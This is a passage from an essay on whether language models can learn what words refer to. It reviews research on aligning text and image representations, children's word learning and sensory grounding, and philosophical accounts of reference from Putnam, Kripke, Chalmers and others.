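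The failure across subject areas matters more for the question of reference. Wikipedia's editors in different countries write about many of the same subjects, such as planets and footballers. So although the program received no translations, the choice of Wikipedia for both languages ensured that the two clouds were about roughly the same things. Even a perfect result would only connect words with other words, like the octopus that learns to translate between two cables.

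### Colours, directions and pictures

Comparisons of text with perception have often relied on labelled pairs. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' vectors for colour words with a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly reflects how different they look. Colours that were close in one tended to be close in the other, and the agreement was better for warm colours than for cool ones. To make the comparison, the researchers had to know which word named which colour.

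Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick used labels more sparingly in 2022. They described small grids to GPT-3 in text, gave it a few examples of direction words, and asked about directions not in the examples. They did the same with colours, written as numerical codes. The largest model often got the new words right, while smaller ones struggled. GPT-3 might have memorised the usual colour codes from its training text, so they also rotated the whole arrangement of colours, and it could still generalise. As with Michael's octopus and the word "lavender", the examples link some words to the world, and what the model has learned from text extends that link to others.

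In 2024, Jiaang Li and colleagues compared four families of language models with three kinds of vision model. They used some labelled pairs of words and images to calculate a rotation that aligned the models' representations, then tested it on other words. The match was partial, closer for larger language models and worse for words with several meanings. The success on new words shows that the language and vision representations have partly similar structures, but the researchers used labelled pairs to align them.

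Anders Søgaard, who worked on this study, the colour study and the one about failed translation, has drawn a stronger conclusion. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), he argues that reference itself is probably learnable from raw text, because higher-order statistics of which words occur together are stable across languages and across kinds of data such as text and images. These statistics include, for example, how the words that occur near "cat" compare with those that occur near "dog". If these patterns arrange words and perceptions in clouds of points with the same shape, a learner could align the clouds without being shown any matched pairs. The studies with labels make it plausible that the shapes are similar, but they don't test whether a learner could find the right rotation by itself.

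### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further and proposed that as neural networks grow, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms.

Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model. The score is the share of those ten images whose captions are also among the ten captions. The test uses the true pairs only to calculate the score, not to fit a map. For DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions, and the language model OpenLlama, the score is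 0.135, where chance would give about 0.01. Stronger language models scored higher, which Huh and colleagues took as a sign of convergence.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this evidence came from how researchers measure similarity. Some measures give higher scores to vectors with more numbers in them, even if the vectors are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best result, so models with more layers have more chances to score high by luck. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times to see what scores arise by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the overall shape of the clouds, but stayed at about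 0.85 for one based on shared neighbours. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which things they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

A collection of 1,024 images is also very small. If it contains only one other car, both models will put that car near the first, however differently they represent cars. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a collection that large, the closest match to a car might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the measure can work on the larger collection.

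The agreement between text and images held steady when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the "local" agreement that survived the shuffling test seems to be agreement about broad categories. Longer captions brought text and images closer only up to about 100 to 250 words, and on a measure that takes every distance into account, the two agreed only 51 to 58 per cent as well as two good vision models did. Missing detail in the captions is evidently not the only reason for the mismatch.

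*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models trained separately on two kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both kinds depict the same world and the examples that training groups together relate the same states of that world. This explains how text and images could produce matching clouds of points. But to rely on the theorem, a learner would already have to know that its two collections depict the same world.

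### Matching with no pairs at all

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate one text model's vectors into another's without training on the same text encoded by both. For some pairs of models, it picked out the right counterpart every time. It did less well with CLIP, which was trained partly on images. Most of these models were trained on similar English texts, so the result is good evidence of how alike such models are, but little evidence of whether text can be matched with anything else.

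Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match text with images directly. For each of ten categories of everyday things, they averaged a vision model's vectors for the photographs and a language model's vectors for several phrases naming the category. They then searched for the matching that best preserved the distances between categories, as in the example of the cats, dogs and aeroplanes. Guessing would get 10 per cent right. With DINOv2 as the vision model, 80 per cent of the matches were correct on one set of photographs and 100 per cent on another.

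The search has to be thorough. In one comparison, two standard shortcuts produced matchings that were less than 40 per cent correct, although the best matching was entirely correct. The program also relied on people having already sorted the photographs into categories. When it formed the groups itself, its best accuracy was 51 per cent.

For more than ten categories, the researchers chose sets whose distances in the two clouds already agreed well, rather than choosing at random. They could do this only because they knew the true pairs. The matches were often accurate for fewer than about 40 categories and got worse as more were added. This shows that favourable sets of categories exist, but a learner who didn't know the true pairs would have no way to select them.

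Some of the shared structure is also superficial. Raw pixels and untrained networks showed the same agreement with text, but more weakly. Schnaus and colleagues suggest this is because related things often appear against similar backgrounds, as animals do against green landscapes.

The newest work, *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, October 2026), matched individual photographs with individual captions without sorting them by category. Its program, GeoWarP, groups the photographs into 30 clusters and the captions into another 30, then matches the clusters by how similar they are to one another. It does this 30 times with new samples and averages the results. Starting from this rough guess, it pairs photographs with captions, calculates a rotation from the pairs, and uses the rotation to find better pairs, repeating the process for 100 rounds.

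The score is the share of wrong captions that were closer to a photograph than its own caption was. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 0. GeoWarP averaged 0.154 over 21 combinations of vision and language models, which means that about 150 wrong captions in a thousand would rank ahead of the right one. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 0.0006. GeoWarP still beat guessing when the photographs and captions came from different collections, averaging 0.236, so it wasn't just recovering a pairing hidden in the data.

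A match this rough can still be useful. Made without any labels, it let the program choose the right name for a photograph from ten categories 47 per cent of the time on average. With one pair of models, other methods needed between 100 and 500 labelled pairs to match photographs and captions as well as GeoWarP did using the shape of the clouds and no labels.

GeoWarP worked best when the two clouds had similar shapes. But the usual ways of measuring that similarity require matched pairs. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether two clouds are similar enough to align. A learner might therefore find a matching without knowing whether it is correct.

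### Who provides the second cloud?

Blind matching would fail, even with a perfect search, if many rearrangements of the world's categories left the distances between them nearly unchanged. Its success is good evidence that broad categories such as ships, birds and lorries have few of these near-symmetries. In the best experiments with ten categories, comparing the two clouds supplied all of the roughly 22 bits that Michael's learner still needed to name its ten states.

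This also counts against Bender and Koller's jumping-dogs example, which assumes that nothing in the training data connects English text with unlabelled photographs. Blind matching shows that the data can contain part of that connection. Counting jumping dogs would take much more than GeoWarP can do, but it is sometimes possible to work out which photographs show dogs.

The same approach may not work for a whole vocabulary. Identifying one matching among all the ways to pair 10,000 words with 10,000 things takes about 118,000 bits of information. A larger vocabulary also provides many more distances to compare, which could help, but most of the added distances are between similar things, such as two breeds of dog, and text and images agree least about those. Schnaus and colleagues note that a concept such as "freedom of speech" may not appear in photographs at all, and that symmetry can leave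 several matchings equally good.

The photographs also aren't a neutral sample of the world. People photograph things they find worth talking about, usually centered in the frame, and researchers collect the pictures under headings taken from language. The captions in GeoWarP's tests were written by people describing pictures, and Schnaus and colleagues point out that most writing isn't produced this way. Some of the agreement between the clouds may therefore come from human habits that shaped both. The matching can still be correct, since people's words are about the things people notice, but success with these collections is a poor guide to what a learner could do with, say, an unattended camera and a library.

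The larger difficulty for Søgaard's conclusion is that the experimenters always give the program a second cloud to match with the first. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) treats the alignment of text and vision as an answer to the octopus argument, because text contains relations rich enough to approximate sensory grounding. The octopus may well get such relations from the cable, but he has no photographs to match them with, and the experiments don't show how he could do without them. They support the claim that reference might be learnable from raw text *together with* unlabelled perception, not from text alone. This is still an important result, and more than many people expected.

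A good match also doesn't settle what either cloud is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection using the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. Suppose something in an animal's head becomes active when the animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. We might say that this activity represents horses and is sometimes mistaken, or that it correctly represents horses-or-cows-in-the-dark. The correlations fit both descriptions. Correlations between a text model and a vision model leave the same ambiguity, so we can't use them to determine which description is right for either model.

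Still, irregular structure can help a learner choose among several candidate worlds. The weather and the shop followed the same pattern only because the example required it, and real collections as rich as Wikipedia are very unlikely to coincide like that. A program with a cloud of words, a cloud of photographs and a cloud of chemical measurements could compare the words with each of the other two and keep the better fit. Conneau and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They chose among rotations without a dictionary, by measuring how close words lay to their supposed translations, and this measure tracked the true accuracy well.

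## Do images, sensors or interaction remove the ambiguity?

The matching programs had to infer which photographs belonged with which words. A child growing up in the weather town has an easier task, because she can see that people write "dax" on the evenings of wet days. Nissani accepts that someone who learns concepts and words together does not face his ambiguity problem. A camera could give a model similar evidence, but some ambiguity would remain however good the camera was.

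### Fewer mappings fit

Suppose a learner receives the town's records together with a photograph of the main street for each day. Let m be a possible mapping from words to things, t a text, and v whatever the camera recorded alongside it. P with the subscript m stands for the probabilities we should expect if m were correct. A mapping is compatible with text alone if

Pₘ(t) = P(t) for every t,

and with the text and photographs together if

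Pₘ(t, v) = P(t, v) for every t and v.

Summing the second equation over every possible v gives the first, so any mapping that satisfies the second also satisfies the first. A new kind of data can therefore shrink the set of compatible mappings or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. Photographs of the record keeper's cellar, for example, would leave it unchanged, because they would look the same whether "dax" meant a wet day or a closed shop.

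One photograph can be enough to rule out a meaning. If it shows rain falling outside an open shop on a day recorded as "dax", then "dax" doesn't mean that the shop was closed, unless the record keeper made a mistake. A photograph of rain alone is weaker evidence. Suppose it also rains one day in three in the shop town, whether or not the shop opens. "Dax" then coincides with rain, or "blick" with dry weather, on five days in nine by chance (1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3). After checking one day's weather, the visitor who could previously only guess between the two towns would still be wrong about 28 per cent of the time. If she checked ten days, far enough apart to be independent, the chance that all ten would match by coincidence is about 0.3 per cent.

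Photographs can't help Quine's linguist decide whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", since any photograph of a rabbit shows both. Sound, smell and touch wouldn't help either, since any instrument that reacts to a rabbit also reacts to its attached parts.

### Are sensor readings just more data?

A picture reaches a model as a list of numbers, and a rain gauge might send only a 1 for a wet day and a 0 for a dry one. The learner's records would read "dax 1", "blick 0" and so on. In the shop town, a sensor on the shop door that sends a 1 when the shop stays closed and a 0 when it opens could produce the same records. The learner receives the same data in both towns, so the proof about them applies again.

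Some experiments test the link between a word and its surroundings but give the model both as symbols. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) uses one vocabulary item for a book in a child's surroundings and another for the spoken word "book", then measures how much the first raises the probability the model assigns to the second.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person senses and every movement they make from birth. A network trained on millions of such recordings would learn to associate the sight of a dog with barking and the word "dog". But it would still only have connected some representations with others, and we would still have to explain what makes any of them about dogs.

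The reply is that a gauge's connection to rain is physical, not another reading. Rain fills a small cup, the cup tips and closes a circuit, and the gauge sends a 1, whether or not anybody describes the process. If an engineer moved the wire to the shop door, the numbers might stay the same, but they would depend on the shopkeeper instead of the rain. Lewis similarly said that an interpretation has to obey a causal constraint, not just make a statement of that constraint true. So the regress can end in a physical process. This helps explain how a signal could be about rain, but it doesn't give the learner a way to know which instrument it is connected to.

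People have the same difficulty in principle, since a brain receives nerve impulses, not rain. If that prevented a model with a camera from identifying rain, it would prevent us too. In practice, rival interpretations become harder to find as the data become richer. A door contact can produce a matching record of one digit a day, but it can't produce photographs of people carrying umbrellas and puddles reflecting the street lamps. Defending the shop reading would then require supposing something like a systematic illusion.

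But a causal link isn't enough for reference. Smoke depends on fire without referring to it. In the theories Mollo and Millière draw on, a system must also use the information a signal carries, and evolution or learning must have given the signal the function of carrying it. Only then can the signal be wrong. Mollo and Millière conclude that CLIP, which learned to pair images with captions, probably doesn't refer to anything, because nothing in its training gave it the task of describing the world correctly. This seems too strict, because if CLIP pairs a photograph of a dog with "a cat", it has made a mistake about something other than language, even if only about a photograph. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that the grounding that matters is the connection to things in the world, but considers the problem unsolved.

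### What action adds

No amount of watching can resolve some ambiguities. Suppose a workshop has a red lamp and a green lamp. Each is on half the time, they match nine times in ten, and neither visibly changes first. The workers say "Red tovs green" but never "Green tovs red". Watching the lamps would not show whether "tovs" means "controls" or "obeys".

| | Red controls green | Green controls red |
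|---|---|---|
| Both on | 45% | 45% |
| Only red on | 5% | 5% |
| Only green on | 5% | 5% |
| Both off | 45% | 45% |
| Green on after the learner switches red on by hand | 90% | 50% |

The first four rows are identical, so a learner who only watches will never find out which lamp controls the other or what "tovs" means. Switching the red lamp on by hand is an *intervention*, which sets something directly and overrides its usual causes. If red controls green, the green lamp will usually come on as well. If red only follows green, switching red on won't affect the green lamp, which will be on half the time as before. A few dozen trials would almost certainly settle both questions.

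A learner can also ask questions. If it sends and receives only text, it still can't distinguish two communities that would give the same answers to everything it might ask. But such a pair is harder to find, because the communities must agree in their answers to questions nobody had thought of before, as well as in what they normally write.

### Games and corrections

A reference game adds objects that both players can see. If there are three objects and the speaker has a different name for each, the learner starts with six possible mappings. The speaker says "dax" and the learner picks up an object. If it is the right one, two mappings remain. If it is wrong and the speaker only says "no", four remain, but if she also points to the right object, two remain, so a full correction is as informative as a success. However, the game cannot show whether a word means "rabbit" or "rabbit parts",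 because anyone who picks up a rabbit also picks up its parts.

Feedback also changes the language people use. Xie and Alanwar describe experiments in which people communicate by drawing. Their pictures turn into arbitrary marks only when the partners can respond to each other, and outsiders can't read those marks. Spoken descriptions also get shorter. In one game, players first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms sticking out in front, but after several rounds they just called it "the ice skater". An eavesdropper who heard only the later rounds would miss the exchange that established what the phrase referred to.

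Developers give language models a kind of correction too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model predicts would rank highly. They usually ask the raters to consider truthfulness. Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the language model a function that involves the world, so that a false answer is a failure even if it is a likely continuation of the text.

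Ratings may give a model's answers a purpose in this way, but they can still provide little information about what its words mean. Suppose a model without a camera has to say what kind of day it was, and raters approve only correct answers. They approve "blick" two times in three in both towns, because two days in three are dry in the weather town and the shop opens on two days in three in the shop town. The prompts, answers and ratings therefore have the same joint distribution in both towns. If the model also receives a photograph of the street, the ratings can show which features of the photograph matter, and this distinguishes the two towns.

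An experiment by Felix Hill and colleagues (2020), which Mollo and Millière discuss, combined all these kinds of evidence. An artificial agent explored a virtual room, looked at an unfamiliar object and received the text "This is a dax". The experimenters then moved everything, told the agent to pick up a dax, and rewarded it if it lifted the right object. Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's words refer to things in the virtual room. In another system, SayCan, a language model breaks requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Mollo and Millière don't think the robot's body helps to ground the model's words, because the model wasn't trained on whether the robot succeeded.

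### How children narrow the choice

Children hear words while looking at things, act on those things and receive corrections. They also seem to prefer some meanings from the start. Psychologists such as Ellen Markman have proposed that children take a new word to name a whole object rather than one of its parts, and expect different words to have different meanings. These preferences act as a prior. They are not evidence against "rabbit part", but they lead children to choose the same meaning as adults, who once had the same preferences.

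Children also use other people's attention to work out what a word refers to. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* reports that by about 12 months, infants are beginning to link objects with labels and can attend selectively to what is relevant. In a 1991 experiment by Dare Baldwin, an adult named one toy while a toddler was looking at another. Toddlers of about 18 months attached the name to the toy the adult was looking at. If they had associated the name with the toy they were looking at themselves, they would have chosen the wrong one.

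Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested how much a model could learn by association without such help. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1 per cent of the child's waking life. Their model had one network for images and another for transcribed speech. Training made the two networks' outputs more alike when a frame and an utterance occurred together, and less alike when they did not.

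To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures from the child's recordings. It chose the right picture 61.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. CLIP, with its far larger training set, scored 66.7 per cent. On pictures of single objects against a white background, the child-trained model managed only 34.7 per cent. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the training data so that utterances went with the wrong frames, accuracy on the first test fell to 26.7 per cent. The shuffled model had received the same speech and the same images, so the pairing made the difference. (Training on false pairs is worse than having no pairs, so this doesn't conflict with the successes of blind matching.)

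Paired data can leave a word ambiguous. People in the recordings mostly said "hand" when the boy wearing the camera was playing with sand, and the model wrongly connected the word with sand. A child can take a hand out of the sand, but the model could learn only from what the camera recorded. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the boy's actions and attention also helped the model.

Later studies have made the task more realistic. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extends the approach to three children, with about seven times as much data. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a model could learn many of the links between words and things even when it saw the recordings only once, in chronological order. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) addressed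 the problem that people often name something shortly before or after it comes into view. Their model divides several nearby frames into candidate objects, tracks each one across the frames, and looks for the object that best fits what was said. This raised accuracy on a cleaner 15-word version of the test from 70.2 to 72.8 per cent. Accuracy rose from 29 to 42 per cent for "basket" but fell from 86 to 75 per cent for "ball". Looking for objects first seems to help a little, at least when the object is small or partly hidden.

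### Colour without sight

People blind from birth show what language can teach about something a person has never perceived. Xie and Alanwar report that blind people's knowledge of what animals look like agrees with sighted people's in most respects, but least well for colour. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny found that colour was also the feature sighted people could most easily put into words, so blind people had not simply memorised descriptions. They seemed to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. Kim and colleagues later found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow, but explained why things have the colours they do in much the same way.

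This supports the view that a learner can acquire many relations among colours, objects and causes without seeing colour. It is weaker evidence about a text-only model, because blind people already know animals, fruit and surfaces through their other senses when they learn what colours these things are.

### Models with cameras

Vision-language models train on far more captioned pictures than any child sees, but Cheng and Cotterell's work with Mandarin subtitles suggests that these pictures do not replace seeing the situation in which somebody speaks.

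A model that receives the relevant picture may still fail to connect every word with it. In *Readout Blindness*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) gave CLIP pictures with two captions that differed in which object was to the left of the other. CLIP's matching score favoured the correct caption 49.6 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Without retraining CLIP, they then used its outputs to find the parts of the picture that best matched each noun, calculated each object's average position, and compared the two positions. This method chose the correct caption 90.5 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 49 per cent with unrelated pictures, so the result did depend on what the pictures showed.

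They also prove that some scores must fail however well a network has learned. If a score treats a caption as an unordered bag of words, it can't distinguish "the cat is left of the dog" from "the dog is left of the cat". CLIP's standard score takes account of word order, so the proof doesn't apply to it, but experiments show that it also fails.

The finding shows that CLIP retains information about where things are, but not that it has learned what "left" means, because the researchers wrote the rule that matched the word to a direction. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose treating anything that evaluators supply in this way as part of the measuring instrument, not the system. Better evidence comes from Qwen3.6, a newer vision-language model that Li and colleagues also tested. It answered correctly 89.7 per cent of the time in ordinary chat,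 without their rule.

A robot can also perform the right task while ignoring its instructions, if the layout of the scene always reveals the task during training. Xie and Alanwar tested this by changing the instruction and leaving the scene alone. In a scene where only the instruction identified the task, one robot controller carried out the instructed task on 97 per cent of trials. In scenes where the layout had always revealed the task in training, it never did. A second controller followed the changed instruction on 28 per cent of trials in those scenes, and on 42 per cent it completed neither the old task nor the new one. The training data were consistent with both following the words and following the layout, and only an intervention could distinguish the two.

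A word may also be well grounded alone and still fail when combined with others. Quigley and Maynard describe an agent in a simple grid world that interpreted each of its symbols accurately but failed on a combination held back from training. The agent would have got the right answer if it had combined its own interpretations by the intended rule.

### Does thought require senses?

Some critics of language models make a stronger claim, that a system without senses can't think at all. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, replies by imagining a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything or form mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man created floating in space, unable to see and with his limbs held apart, who would still be aware that he existed. Chalmers begins with a being that thinks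 only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. We can apparently conceive of such a being without contradiction, and he holds that anything we can conceive of this way is possible unless there is a particular reason to deny it.

Several theories might supply such a reason. Concept empiricists think that concepts consist partly of sensory representations, externalists think that thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, and other philosophers tie thought to the body or to action. Chalmers replies to them all in much the same way, granting that some thought requires these things, since the concept of red may well depend on sight and the concept of water on some connection with water. But to rule out the pure thinker, all thought would have to require them, and it is much harder to believe that the concepts "two" and "plus" do.

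An empiricist can object that we use concepts acquired through our senses to imagine the pure thinker, so such a thinker may be less conceivable than it seems. Chalmers admits that his arguments are not conclusive and that someone might yet discover a hidden connection between thinking and sensing. But his arguments do shift the burden of proof to critics, who now have to explain how arithmetic depends on the senses.

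Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker's thoughts would be limited. It could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or perhaps "dancing", and its ideas about the external world would mostly concern structure, for example that certain quantities exist and obey certain laws. Newman's objection is that any collection with enough members has any given structure, which could make such thoughts almost empty. Chalmers can avoid this because he also allows the thinker the concepts of cause and law, which exclude arbitrary relations. His defence depends on whether anyone could have those concepts without having felt a push or seen one thing move another.

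If the thinker could also exchange text with people, Chalmers believes it could think about Barack Obama, because other people's use of the name would connect it to him. But it might still be unable to tell its own situation from one in which the same messages were about somebody else, so being able to think doesn't guarantee being able to identify what one's words are about. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* raises the separate objection that only a speaker's intentions can settle which of several interpretations of an expression is correct. If language models have no such intentions, adding a camera wouldn't obviously give them any.

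Chalmers leaves open why an image file should give a model sensory concepts if a written description does not. Both reach the model as binary digits, and a powerful model could process an image written out as text. He tentatively suggests that reading such text might count as a sort of sensing. The source of the numbers matters more for identification than the file format. A list of pixel values, paired with the words people used at the time, is evidence from a camera even if it arrives as text.

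### Which ambiguities remain

These examples differ in what it takes to separate the rival readings:

| Expression | Rival readings | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| "dax" | wet day, closed shop | seeing the street |
| "left" | one side, its mirror image | a picture or object that both speakers share |
| "hand" | hand, sand | seeing the two apart, or moving one of them |
| "tovs" | controls, obeys | switching a lamp by hand |
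| "gavagai" | rabbit, undetached rabbit part | no observation or action of the kinds described here |
| every word at once | ordinary referents, their proxies | no observation or action |

To learn "hand", a learner can wait instead of acting, since the child will sooner or later wave without any sand nearby. Waiting won't help with the lamps unless something else happens to disturb one of them. A learner can also use other people's experiments, but only if someone has done the relevant one and the learner can understand the report.

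The proxies would remain even between twin sisters who had shared every experience and corrected each other's speech for years, so the proxies can't be what sets models apart from people.

Human speakers also disagree about what words mean, and they usually don't discover it even though they could. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, and estimated 10 to 30 in the whole population. The speakers generally assumed that everyone else meant the same thing they did.

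## Must a speaker be able to tell the two languages apart in order to refer?

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam (1975) described speakers who could not have discovered how their words differed, and argued that the words still referred to different things. By contrast, two people who use "penguin" slightly differently could discover the difference by discussing how they use the word.

### Twin Earth

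Earlier theories had mostly assumed that knowing a word's meaning is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that the meaning determines which things the word is true of. If both assumptions are correct, two people in exactly the same psychological state can't use a word for different things. (Putnam had in mind only states that don't require anything else to exist. Being jealous of a neighbour doesn't qualify, because there has to be a neighbour.)

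Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is a compound with a long formula, which he shortens to XYZ, instead of H₂O. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants, who speak English, call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word meant the same on both planets. After analyzing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

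In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart. Oscar, an ordinary English speaker on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs, feelings and inner monologue. Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" still referred to H₂O and his counterpart's to XYZ, although their scientists would have needed about fifty more years to find this out.

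Putnam argues that someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" intends the word to apply to whatever is the *same liquid* as the stuff in the glass. Finding out whether two liquids are the same can take a great deal of research. On this view, if Oscar had called a glass of XYZ "water" in 1750, he would have made a mistake that nobody could yet correct. A reader who doesn't share this intuition can still say that "water" was vague in 1750 and covered both liquids until chemists made it more precise, and Putnam has no proof that this is wrong.

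Critics also point out that human bodies are largely water, so Oscar's counterpart couldn't be an exact copy of him. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. Suppose only a metallurgist can tell aluminium pans from molybdenum ones, and that on Twin Earth both the metals and their names are swapped. Ordinary speakers on the two planets could then be in the same state when they say "aluminium" but refer to different metals.

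Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and thought of each only as a common deciduous tree. But his word "elm" still referred to elms, because he relied on other people who could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour, and concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head!"

The elm example shows that a speaker can refer without being able to tell the candidates apart, provided somebody else can. The water example goes further, because in 1750 nobody could. If Putnam is right, a text-only model's inability to tell a wet day from a closed shop doesn't by itself prevent its word "dax" from referring to one of them. This doesn't show that the word does refer, because Oscar had drunk water, whereas the model has only received records.

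### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen apply Putnam's reasoning to language models. They imagine ants at a picnic whose trail happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while Luke, the student who knows of Peano only from one false sentence, sends the same words in a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano and the ants have said nothing, even though Luke couldn't pick out Peano any better than they could. Luke refers to Peano because his use of the name goes back, through other people's uses, to Peano himself.

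A model's training text has this kind of history too, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's word "Peano" to refer to the man, though they don't claim to have proved it. In their view, the question is whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way. They count it in the model's favour that it takes part in conversations much as people do. Perhaps membership also requires drawing some of the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, but these should be the easiest part of language for a model to learn from text.

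They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that displays text and sends his replies. He gradually learns to use it and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. The example shows that someone can talk about a thing without sensory contact with it, but it is less helpful about models. Izzy has a human brain and apparently wants to get out, so we readily credit him with intentions, which critics of the argument deny that models have.

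If history fixes reference, identical models trained in the weather town and the shop town use "dax" for different things. Suppose both predict "dax" for tomorrow. If it rains in the first town and the shop opens in the second, one prediction is true and the other false, although the same calculation produced both. If somebody then mixed up the disks holding the two models, each model's "dax" would presumably still refer to what it did before, but nobody could tell from the files which thing that was.

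This is compatible with Bender and Koller's main argument. As Mandelkern and Linzen note, that argument is about whether a model can *learn* the relation between words and things, not whether its output could be meaningful.

### Joining the chain

Saul Kripke proposed that a name's reference passes from speaker to speaker. In his account, people first attach a name to something, usually by pointing to it or describing it. Others pick up the name and intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Kripke included this intention because a speaker can also reuse a name for something else. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, my word no longer refers to the emperor.

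Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that the names models produce refer even if models have no mental states, and therefore none of the intentions that reference seems to require. The argument separates learning a name from using it later. People mostly use familiar names automatically, without intending each time to use them as others do. For later use, it is enough that the speaker hasn't decided to use the name differently, and a model that makes no decisions meets that condition.

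Learning a name requires something that connects the newcomer's use to the existing one. In people, an intention makes this connection. Koch thinks that in models the design makes it, since developers build them to use words as they are used in the training texts. The argument also covers words like "gold", "tiger" and "money", which apply to anything of the same type as certain examples. People pass these words on much as they pass on names.

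The two towns show that people can use words in the same pattern but for different things. This doesn't undermine Koch's argument, because the argument doesn't rely on the pattern to determine reference. It requires only that the words come through an unbroken chain from a community where they already refer.

But this condition is so easy to meet that a clockwork toy could do it. Such a toy, built in the weather town, might produce imaginary records by rolling a ten-sided die. It prints "blick" on a 7 or less if the last word was "blick", and on a 6 or less if the last word was "dax". Otherwise it prints "dax". The toy's maker took these numbers from the town's records, so the toy uses the words as the records do and can't decide to do otherwise. By Koch's standard, "dax" on its paper strip refers to wet days. That isn't absurd, since a sentence assembled at random from English words can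 still be an English sentence. But it means a model's words could refer in this sense without the model understanding anything. Koch's claim is only about what the words stand for, not what the model is trying to talk about.

### Water and oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history alone can't fix its reference. The argument starts from the view that to explain why something is so, we have to explain why it is so *rather than* something else, by citing a difference between the two. For example, about one in ten people with untreated syphilis develop a disease called paresis. Untreated syphilis explains why John, rather than José, who never had syphilis, has paresis, but not why John has it rather than another untreated patient.

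History explains why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ. When people on Earth used the word, H₂O was there and XYZ was not. But history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because oxygen was there wherever H₂O was.

According to Ostertag, chemists don't reserve the word "water" for pure H₂O, so we can't appeal to ordinary speakers' deference to such a use. A chemist who wants more warm water to keep a reaction at the right temperature will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, but one running an isotopically sensitive experiment won't. Even if chemists agreed on a strict scientific use, we would have to explain how everybody else defers to that use and not to the one in a chemist's request for a glass of water. That explanation would probably rely on the beliefs and abilities that the appeal to history was meant to replace.

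In the weather town, people wrote "dax" when it rained, but also when the pavement got wet, so history alone doesn't explain why the word means a wet day and not a day of wet pavements. It does explain why the word has nothing to do with the shop, the contrast that matters for the two-towns case. Mandelkern and Linzen could also reply that they needn't explain how people's words got such precise meanings. The model might inherit the word's precise meaning from the townspeople, whatever ruled out the pavements for them.

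That reply works only if a model can inherit reference, and Ostertag points out that Kripke's account requires an intention for this. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle prevents models' words from referring if models can have that intention or don't need it to borrow a word, so the disagreement is mainly about intentions.

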